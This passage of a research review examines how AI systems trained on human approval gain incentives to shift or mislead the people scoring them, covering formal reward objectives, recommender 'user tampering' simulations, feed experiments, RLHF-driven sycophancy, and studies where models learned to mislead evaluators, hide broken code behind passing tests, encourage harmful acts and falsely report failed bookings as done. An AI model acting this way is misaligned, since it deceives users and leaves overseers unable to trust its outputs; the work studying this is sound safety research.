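Two more examples help to separate the possible objectives. In the first, adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even though poetry would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each step of it at −10. In the second, a reader enjoys clickbait when clicking but then loses faith in the recommendations and gives lower scores from then on. Ordinary news stands in for inaction here, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice by the paper's own account.

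In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that the person in state θ gives to step t. θ₀ is the person's state at the start, θₜ the state at step t, and θ_H the state at the end. P₀ is a probability under inaction, and EUθ(π) is the expected total score if the person in state θ scored every step of policy π. Bob starts in his natural state, and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | Clickbait reader |
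|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ r(θₜ, t) | Converted | Left alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | Σₜ r(θ_H, t) | Converted | Made a poet until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | Σₜ r(θ₀, t) | Left alone | Made a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) × r(θ, t) | Left alone | Made a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ r(θₜ, t), but only with policies that leave the person's evolution as it is under inaction | Left alone | Left alone | News |
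| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t), for the current step only | Left alone | Made a poet | Clickbait until disillusioned |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ r(θ*, t), for one chosen state θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | A policy with EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π₀) for every θ, which no other such policy improves on | Left alone | Left alone | News |

Real-time reward adds up the reward at each moment, judged by the person's preferences at that moment. The system that converted Bob was maximizing this sum. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to using real-time reward, because they count clicks as users make them. This objective handles Derek's case well, since his unhappiness as a poet counts while it lasts.

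Final reward relies on the idea that people judge best in retrospect. It also gives the system the most freedom to change them, because their earlier objections don't count. Even with a single step, converting Bob scores best, because the converted Bob rates his conversion at +100, against 10 for being left alone. RLHF resembles this objective if each word of an answer counts as a step, since the rater reads to the end and then judges in whatever frame of mind the answer has left her. In Derek's case, the best plan pushes him to live as a poet and lets him stop at the last step, apparently so that the Derek who gives the final verdict has his old ambition back and admires the years he spent on it.

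Bob had already been influenced, and initial reward locked him in where he was. In another example, a developer learns what a therapy user called Charlie wants and then trains a chatbot to provide it over long conversations. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would soon have questioned them himself. Initial reward can also give a system an incentive to change people, even though their later preferences never count. Derek, for example, initially wants a life that would turn him into someone who doesn't want it, and the objective doesn't count how he feels once he gets there.

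The natural shifts reward objective uses the scores the person would have given at each step had the system done nothing. This leaves room for people to grow, but not for a system to help them grow faster. It fails with clickbait because the reader who supplies the scores never received any and so never tired of it. The hundredth item therefore scores as well as the first. The practical counterpart of this objective is the verdict of an overseer who has not been exposed to the system, which has the same problem because she does not feel harms that build up only through exposure.

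Constrained real-time reward forbids the system from influencing its overseer and lets it do its best within that limit. In most of the examples, inaction is the only option left, and a tutoring program could not operate under this rule.

Myopic reward counts only the current score, so the system gains nothing from changing people to raise later scores. It can still change them while pursuing the current one, as in the clickbait example. RLHF resembles myopic reward if a whole reply counts as one step, but it can resemble final reward if time is divided differently.

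Privileged reward uses the overseer's scores from one chosen cognitive state throughout. This is fine if the state is well chosen, but choosing it was the original problem. Some have proposed an idealised state, although nobody in such a state is available to give scores. In 2004, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

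Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability. The system may do only what every version of the person it could bring about rates at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making another worse off. Taylor, for instance, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up with, but all the Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career, and the criterion gives no basis for choosing between them. The other seven objectives can all select a policy that leaves some version of the person worse off than if the system had never existed.

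Requiring every version to approve makes the system cautious, because a single dissenting version can block everything. Natural Bob, for example, blocks all conspiracy content. If no action passes in some setting, the paper suggests, developers might ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a recommender, but it is harder to apply to a system that supports expert overseers, because a good correction to an expert's standards may look bad by those standards.

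A further example suggests that no ninth formula will do better. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates while tired and welcomes once energised. Her scores and transitions are identical to Bob's. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. A better model would record what differs between them, such as whether the content is true, which means that the information needed to judge an influence has to come from outside the person's approval.

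### Why no planning horizon is safe

Converting Bob benefited his system only after three steps, so a developer might keep the planning horizon short to prevent this. Before 2024, some researchers recommended short-sighted systems, while others described short-sighted systems that influenced people anyway.

A system that looks five steps ahead can't learn a manipulation that takes ten, and influence that brings a loss at first needs time to produce a gain. But a short horizon also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait is the best choice over one step, because the reader's disappointment comes later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

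Theorem 1 in the paper gives a condition under which a long enough horizon always produces an influence incentive. It covers cases with two cognitive states and no chance events, in which the system can change the person only once, and permanently. If some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without the change, by some fixed margin, then beyond a certain horizon every optimal policy under real-time reward changes the person.

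The system needs a finite number of steps to reach the point of change and loses a finite amount, C, along the way. Afterwards it gains about ε per step, so it makes up this loss after roughly C/ε steps. C includes the person's objection beforehand. A stronger objection delays the point at which influencing the person produces a net gain, but no finite objection can prevent it, because the objection is counted only once while the gain continues with every step.

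The theorem does not imply that short horizons are safe, or that the incentive grows steadily with the horizon. In one case, inaction earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better plan for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for all others. In another case, deliberately contrived, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one. A real system also has many kinds of influence available, each worthwhile at different horizons. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could make it worthwhile to encourage addictive habits that a system with a shorter horizon would never have found.

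It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender that chooses one video at a time looks myopic, but it may choose each video to maximize the predicted length of the whole viewing session. If engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on data from the last version, the process amounts to a standard algorithm for long-horizon planning, and it reaches the same policy as a long-horizon planner if the predictions are accurate enough. Anyone relying on a short horizon as a safeguard therefore has to examine the metric and the retraining schedule as well as the algorithm.

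### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Later papers accept that someone has to make a value judgment and disagree mostly about which one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgments shift between rounds of questions. It argues that some shifts are legitimate and an AI system should follow them, while others are not and developers may want to disregard them. Telling them apart requires knowing why a judgment changed, for example whether the later answer reflects fuller thought about the information presented. Methods that treat every inconsistency as random noise would discard the legitimate changes too.

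Replying to the 2024 model, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that unambiguous desirability will often recommend doing nothing, because inaction always satisfies it. Their practical complaint is fair, but their reason is not quite right. Inaction always passes the first half of the test, but it fails the second half whenever some action is better for one version of the person and worse for none, as with Taylor. The criterion recommends doing nothing only when the versions disagree enough.

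Instead of forbidding influence, they would ration it. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the average preferences that a policy produces at step t and those that a baseline policy would produce. A policy is acceptable only if

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B

where δ limits the speed of change and B the total. The baseline need not be inaction. For a teaching program it might be a human tutor. Further conditions require that the person at the end does not regret the course taken, and that the system does not make factual errors in the person's beliefs worse.

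The condition on factual errors is the most useful one for oversight because it separates an overseer who has learned something from one who has been misled. The condition on regret relies on the final self's judgment, so it has the same weakness as final reward, though the limits on the speed and total amount of change reduce it. Those limits compare averages, so a system that pushed half its users one way and half the other could pass with a distance near zero, whereas the 2024 definition compares whole distributions and would detect the change. Kanwal and Tran don't specify δ, B, the distance measure or the baseline, and they test none of this on people or in simulation.

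Others have worked on the opposite danger, that a system holds people to what they used to want. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model users who each have a personal assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V and updates it at rate λ. Meanwhile the user's values move toward M with strength α, and toward E, the values that best fit current conditions, at rate w. If conditions drift at a steady speed v, and one leaves out social pressure and random exploration, the equations imply that the user trails behind by a constant gap:

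E − V = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

The gap would be v / w without the assistant's pull, and it doubles if α equals λ. An assistant that updates slowly and influences its user strongly therefore keeps the user out of date, which is a milder form of the lock-in that initial reward produced for Bob. The model also contains what Tomašev and colleagues call trust traps. How much people use the assistant depends on how well it matches them, so a user keeps trusting an assistant that matches them even when both no longer match the world.

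The paper concludes that alignment should adapt over time. But in its model, adapting is good by definition, because a user's utility is highest when her values fit current conditions. The paper acknowledges that resisting social change can be a moral duty. A safety reviewer whose standards lag behind her company's may be out of date, or she may be the only person still applying the right standards.

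The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a compromise in which a person decides using a weighted average of her past, present and future values. Carroll and colleagues regard this as real progress but see two problems. Someone who resets the weights at each decision may make plans and then abandon them. A person's present values also already include a view on how much her other selves should count, as when natural Bob rejects the happiness of the conspiracy theorist he might become. AI influence adds a further problem, because any weight given to future selves gives the system a reason to shape them.

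### The objectives beside the clinical strategies

Several of Meier and D'Sa's strategies for brain stimulation patients like Ruth closely resemble some of Carroll and colleagues' eight training objectives, though neither paper covers the other's subject.

Following the patient's latest decision resembles final reward. The rule is merely arbitrary in a hospital, but when developers train a system on it, they create an incentive to influence the overseer, because they select for whatever behaviour leads the overseer to give a good last answer.

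Following the earliest decision is similar to using initial reward. Neither guarantees that the judge is uninfluenced. Ruth's stimulator was already on at her first consultation, and Bob may already have been a conspiracy theorist when the developer first asked him. However, Ruth's first answer would settle one operation, whereas initial reward keeps governing what the system does long after the person has changed her mind.

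The rule that follows Ruth's usual device state is closest to privileged reward, with the stimulated state as the privileged one. An inaction baseline would instead favor Ruth's judgment with the device off, although that state is no more neutral than the stimulated one.

Redesigning the options until Ruth gives the same answer in both states resembles unambiguous desirability. But her doctors have to satisfy only two versions of her and can invent new options, whereas the formal criterion uses a fixed set of actions and requires satisfying every version of the overseer that the system could bring about. Inaction is always available as a fallback under the criterion, which is harmless for Bob but would leave Ruth's cancer untreated. Doctors can force agreement by narrowing the choices, and a developer can do the same by leaving an inconvenient cognitive state out of Θ.

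None of the eight objectives has an equivalent of letting Ruth read the reasons she gave in her other state. A reward function records how strongly each version of a person favours a step, but not why, so one version can show another only a number. One could add the conversation to the model as an action that moves Ruth into a third state, in which she has read both sets of reasons. But the conversation would then be one more influence, and her new state one more θ, with no better claim to authority than the others. To give it a better claim, people would need to be able to score the way they change as well as the result, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't express this directly.

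## Recommender systems that change the preferences they are scored on

The users of a feed act as its overseers, and their clicks serve as their judgments of it. If the feed also changes what they like, the recommender can get better judgments either by finding what they want or by changing it.

Arguments about this often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- The objective rewards shifting users.
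- A particular recommender has learned to shift its users.
- Users have in fact shifted.

Even if a recommender's training objective rewards manipulating users, the system may never learn to do it. A feed can also change people when nothing in its training rewarded the change.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for when a recommender raises its future score by changing its users' preferences instead of serving them. They analyse recommenders that plan for clicks over a whole series of recommendations. At each step t, the recommender's state Sₜ records recent recommendations and clicks. The recommender makes a recommendation Aₜ and receives a reward Rₜ that depends on the user's response.

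The record leaves out why people click. Suppose two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because politics interests her and the other because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but she is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable θₜ for the user's hidden interests, which affect clicks and which recommendations may alter. They draw the result as a causal influence diagram, where arrows run from each variable to the ones it affects. A recommendation can lead to a reward by either of these routes:

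Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

In the shorter route, the user clicks on the article, as the designers intended. In the longer one, the article changes the user's interests in a way that makes them more likely to click on the next article.

User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can raise its expected reward by changing users' interests. A recommender "exploits" it if, in some state, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, under the same training, if recommendations had no effect on interests. This second definition is a little too wide. If people tire of a subject after seeing a lot of it, a recommender that learned to change the subject would count as exploiting user tampering, even though it was only adapting to their loss of interest.

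To test whether an algorithm would find the longer route, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The only way to change people in the simulation is to show partisans articles from the opposing side, which makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. This effect greatly simplifies findings by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues on exposure to opposing views.

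Provoking this user could increase total clicks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the 75% limit, those ten would get one click and the 20 left-wing articles after them would get 15, for a total of 16.

The researchers trained an agent by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them left-wing articles after they had moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and followed the same pattern with types of user it had not been trained on. The agent had no way to polarise centrists in the simulation, and with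 them it kept to their initial preferences. This contrast is good evidence that it had learned to use the polarising effect.

The tampering gained few extra clicks, however. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source got about as many. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on tampering when a policy that got similar results was available. But about a third of random recommendations to a partisan come from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarised people somewhat. Its results therefore don't cleanly measure how many clicks a recommender could get without polarising anyone.

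Remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the rule that scores it or with its own estimate of that rule, mostly do not carry over to recommenders. A recommender can change the user, whom the algorithm treats as part of its environment, while the rule stays fixed and a click is always worth the same. Three remedies proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues require that the hidden quantity at risk of tampering does not affect the states the system observes next. Recommenders fail this condition because they must observe clicks to learn, and clicks depend on users' interests.

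A fourth remedy rewards the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original interests predicts. This could work in principle, but it has the same lock-in problem as initial reward.

### Two earlier simulations

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that designers cannot reliably avoid these problems by building a recommender that considers only the next click. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner would not act on it even with unlimited training. The incentive to change users is normally hidden when the learner is short-sighted. The researchers examined whether a new training procedure could reveal it while the scoring rule stayed the same.

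In one test, an agent could give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. An agent trained only on its current reward should refuse this trade, and simple agents did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the trade, because learners already receiving the full point from an earlier trade scored higher and were copied. Even without population-based training, a Q-learning agent set to ignore future rewards made the trade 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

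Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicted which articles users would click. They designed the simulation so that seeing an article at the top of the page increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60% showed this extra drift. Rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from changes it had made, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

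The simulated audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. A recommender can therefore raise average approval among its users without changing anyone's mind, because people who dislike the feed leave.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method meant to predict such changes before a platform releases a new recommender. The method learns from users' past choices how their preferences develop, then forecasts how they would develop under the new system. It scores the items users choose against three sets of preferences: the ones they have at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if shown random items, which stand in for having no recommender. Penalised training maximises the sum of the three scores, so a recommender gains less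 by shifting users' preferences away from what they would otherwise have been.

The test used simulated users who behaved more predictably if they held certain preferences. Predictable users are easier to please, which gave the recommender a reason to move people towards those preferences. These are average totals over 1,000 simulated histories:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
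|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value by the preferences its users started with. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a larger loss than the "slight" one the paper describes. Penalised training improved the sum, as expected, since the recommender was trained to do so. More usefully, it still improved the sum when the researchers trained the recommender on forecasts instead of the simulation's true dynamics, scoring 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised version. However, the forecasts overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum, putting it at 7.17.

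All three simulations included, by design, users whose preferences could be shifted and a reward for shifting them. The results show that ordinary algorithms can find this way to earn reward, but they are not evidence that a real platform's recommender has done so.

### Political attitudes on real platforms

Audits compare what a feed shows with a baseline, such as the same posts in chronological order. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reviews several audits that found X's algorithm amplified right-leaning, political or low-credibility posts. Audits cannot show whether anyone's views changed, so researchers also run experiments on users.

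During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources also found no detectable effect on attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, may have found out why. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable,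 compared with 20% of those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on political views. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the asymmetry arises because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is turned off. In a small subsample, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts even in their chronological feeds. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the others in unmeasured ways, which could account for part of the asymmetry.

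*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) had already made a similar objection to the Meta experiments. Changing someone's feed for a while does not undo a network of contacts that the algorithm helped build. A chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared.

Lasting influence is a serious problem for any check that compares overseers with the AI system on and off. If a feed has already changed whom people follow, switching off the algorithm leaves much of its influence in place, unlike switching off a brain stimulator, so the comparison may show no effect even though there was one. Comparing them with people who have not yet been exposed is more informative.

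Researchers have also tried to shift attitudes deliberately. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five alternative rankings, which promoted material such as constructive posts or reliable news. Together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of feelings towards the parties. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The experiment covered only desktop use, so changing the whole platform might have a larger effect.

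Of the five rankings, the one that added news had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation, 0.044 standard deviations, but it also worsened users' reported experiences by 0.068. A platform that relied on those reports could easily have dropped the ranking.

### A campaign that retrained a recommender

Evidence about tastes is scarcer than evidence about politics. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign meant to get users of one of China's largest short-video platforms to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos reminding viewers that it was late. For about a week in spring 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of users, until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

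The campaign backfired. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, though the difference in total use had disappeared.

The feeds had also changed. Over those eight weeks, games made up about 4.07% of treated users' recommendations, against 3.92% in the control group, while the share of books fell. The changes were small, but the categories that gained most were those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign.

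Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and, because it rarely showed them any, collected little evidence that could correct the estimate. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender kept using it after the boost ended. They infer this from the feeds and from viewing behaviour. They estimate that seeing a reminder increased late-night use by 93% among people who saw one because of the campaign. This effect is remarkably large for one video of under 30 seconds and needs replication. They also report that the effect on celebrity recommendations was greatest for users with moderate previous exposure, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

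On this account, the campaign changed the recommender's estimate of people's tastes but not the tastes themselves. The data don't fully establish this, because treated users also watched a larger share of what the recommender offered them in almost every category, either because it was choosing better videos or because they had become keener to watch. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, raises the further possibility that people discover their own preferences through what they consume. Varied exposure helps them do so, but consuming things only in the same combinations can preserve a mistaken idea of what they like.

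Showing both groups the same videos would help distinguish a feed that matches users better from one that has changed their preferences. Kanwal and Tran suggest a measure of this kind, which compares people's choices in a fixed context when preferences cannot be observed directly.

The platform's managers were also overseers, and they had intervened to reduce late-night use. If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender learned during training how to use the managers' intervention to increase late-night use. A week-long trial would have shown the increase but not how long it lasted.

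There is still no good evidence that a real recommender has learned to shift its users' preferences. X's algorithm could have moved opinions by promoting engaging posts, many of them from conservative activists, without being rewarded for changing anyone's mind. Stray and colleagues tested rankings that changed attitudes by promoting kinds of content that researchers had chosen in advance. A direct test, following Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, would compare a deployed recommender with an otherwise identical one whose training did not reward it for the effects of changing users. Outsiders cannot run that test without the platform's data and training system.

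## Training that rewards outputs for winning approval

Chatbot developers ask raters to judge whether an answer is good, but raters reward what looks good to them in the time they have. A model can therefore raise its score by improving its answers or by making bad answers look better.

### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the problem using three rewards:

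- The true reward, R*, measures what the developer actually wants, such as whether a program works. Experts with unlimited time can usually establish it, but they cost too much to use throughout training.
- The human reward, R^human, is the verdict of a person with limited time, who may miss a subtle error or trust a confident tone.
- The proxy reward, R^train, is the automatic score used in training. It usually comes from a reward model, which has learned to imitate human verdicts.

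Training sometimes raises the proxy reward by exploiting a quirk of the proxy that human judges don't share. A summarising model trained on an automatic measure of quality produced barely readable summaries. People notice failures like this and reject them. Oversight is harder when the reward model has learned a human weakness. If authoritative-sounding arguments sway raters, such arguments will also raise the proxy reward, and the trained model may then use them to persuade the developer who spot-checks its answers.

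### How a slight bias among raters grows

Work led by Mrinank Sharma, summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when training on biased ratings makes a model more sycophantic.

They assume that training maximises reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer y to a prompt x by an exponential of its reward r, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

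π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

Here β is the optimisation pressure, or how hard training pursues reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. If the model agreed with probability p before training, that probability changes by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

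Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into scores, sets the difference between the two scores to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers the other, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β, where β is how strongly training optimizes for the score.

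| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

The raters leaned only slightly towards agreement, but under strong pressure a model that used to agree 30% of the time agrees almost always. Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely protected, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero, though the 1% row shows that this protection has limits.

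Checking average scores may not reveal the problem. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Correcting answers average 0.5 and agreeing answers 0.3, and at β = 0.1 training makes the model correct people more often. At β = 1 it makes the model agree more often, because the exponential gives the few very high scores so much weight. Agreement can also increase without retraining if a developer generates several answers to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one.

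In computational experiments across several models and datasets, the difference in reward between correct answers and answers that agreed with a false belief predicted which kind would become more common with training. The reward often favoured agreement with the false belief, though not on every prompt. By the same mathematics, training makes correct answers more common when they receive the higher reward.

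### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model trained on a proxy reward would also fool people. In one task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and once with a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots.

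The other task was programming. A pilot study had found that people checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the proxy reward counted a program as correct if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This crude rule matched human verdicts almost as well as people matched each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. For each task, they judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers paid both groups more for correct verdicts.

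| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| False approval rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approval rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

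Correctness barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was unearned. The rate of false approvals rose by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming. The evaluators did not put less effort into checking the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540.

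The training made the model's outputs harder to judge but left the evaluators as able as before, although Wen and colleagues describe it as weakening people's ability to evaluate. On reading questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterwards its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. On programming tasks, the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

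The researchers also trained models on the true reward. These models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the proxy caused the problem, so it is important to know exactly what information the proxy had access to.

### The missing stories

Two years later, another group (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the proxy in the reading experiments had access to very little information. They had planned to build on the study and were running its code when they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

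The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. When the reviewers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Training this way rewards persuasiveness and gives the model little chance of learning to be correct.

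The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters cannot read long documents in full either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention these choices and presents its training as standard. They add that judges in the earlier work that the design drew on had other aids for checking an argument.

They then repaired one of the three settings, reading with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy and the proxy reward then rose together during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

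It is less clear how much each repair contributed. When the reviewers kept the new model but left out the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story clearly explains most of the gain. But even without the story, accuracy no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must account for part of the difference.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors are more convincing than before. If false approval rose as much as it did originally, from 46.7% to 70.2%, people would still approve fewer wrong answers, about 20 per 100 answers instead of 24, because only 28 would be wrong instead of 51. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward or on programming. They found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions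 and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that are hard to read.

They question the experiment and the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF with paid raters. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Carroll is also the lead author of the formal model of influence incentives, so he does not dismiss the danger.

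The original study still shows that real people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. But its reading result is best treated as evidence about what happens when a model cannot find the right answer and the reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That may become common as AI systems take on work too long or difficult for raters to check, but the study does not show how common it was in 2024. The programming result has held up better so far, though it is based on ten students and was borderline significant (p = 0.049).

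### Feedback from users instead of paid raters

Developers can also train on feedback from a chatbot's own users, which costs nothing to collect and reflects whether customers are satisfied. This feedback is easier to exploit than a paid rater's score because a user reveals a lot about themselves in conversation, and the model can adapt to them. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

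Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where this could lead. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The experiment covered four situations:

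- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users could not see the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead far more often.
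- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever views the user's question implied.

The advice conversations come closest to the influence incentive defined earlier. By design, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated later replies more highly, so the chatbot earned its reward by first changing what the user did. In the political conversations, it only had to match views the user already held.

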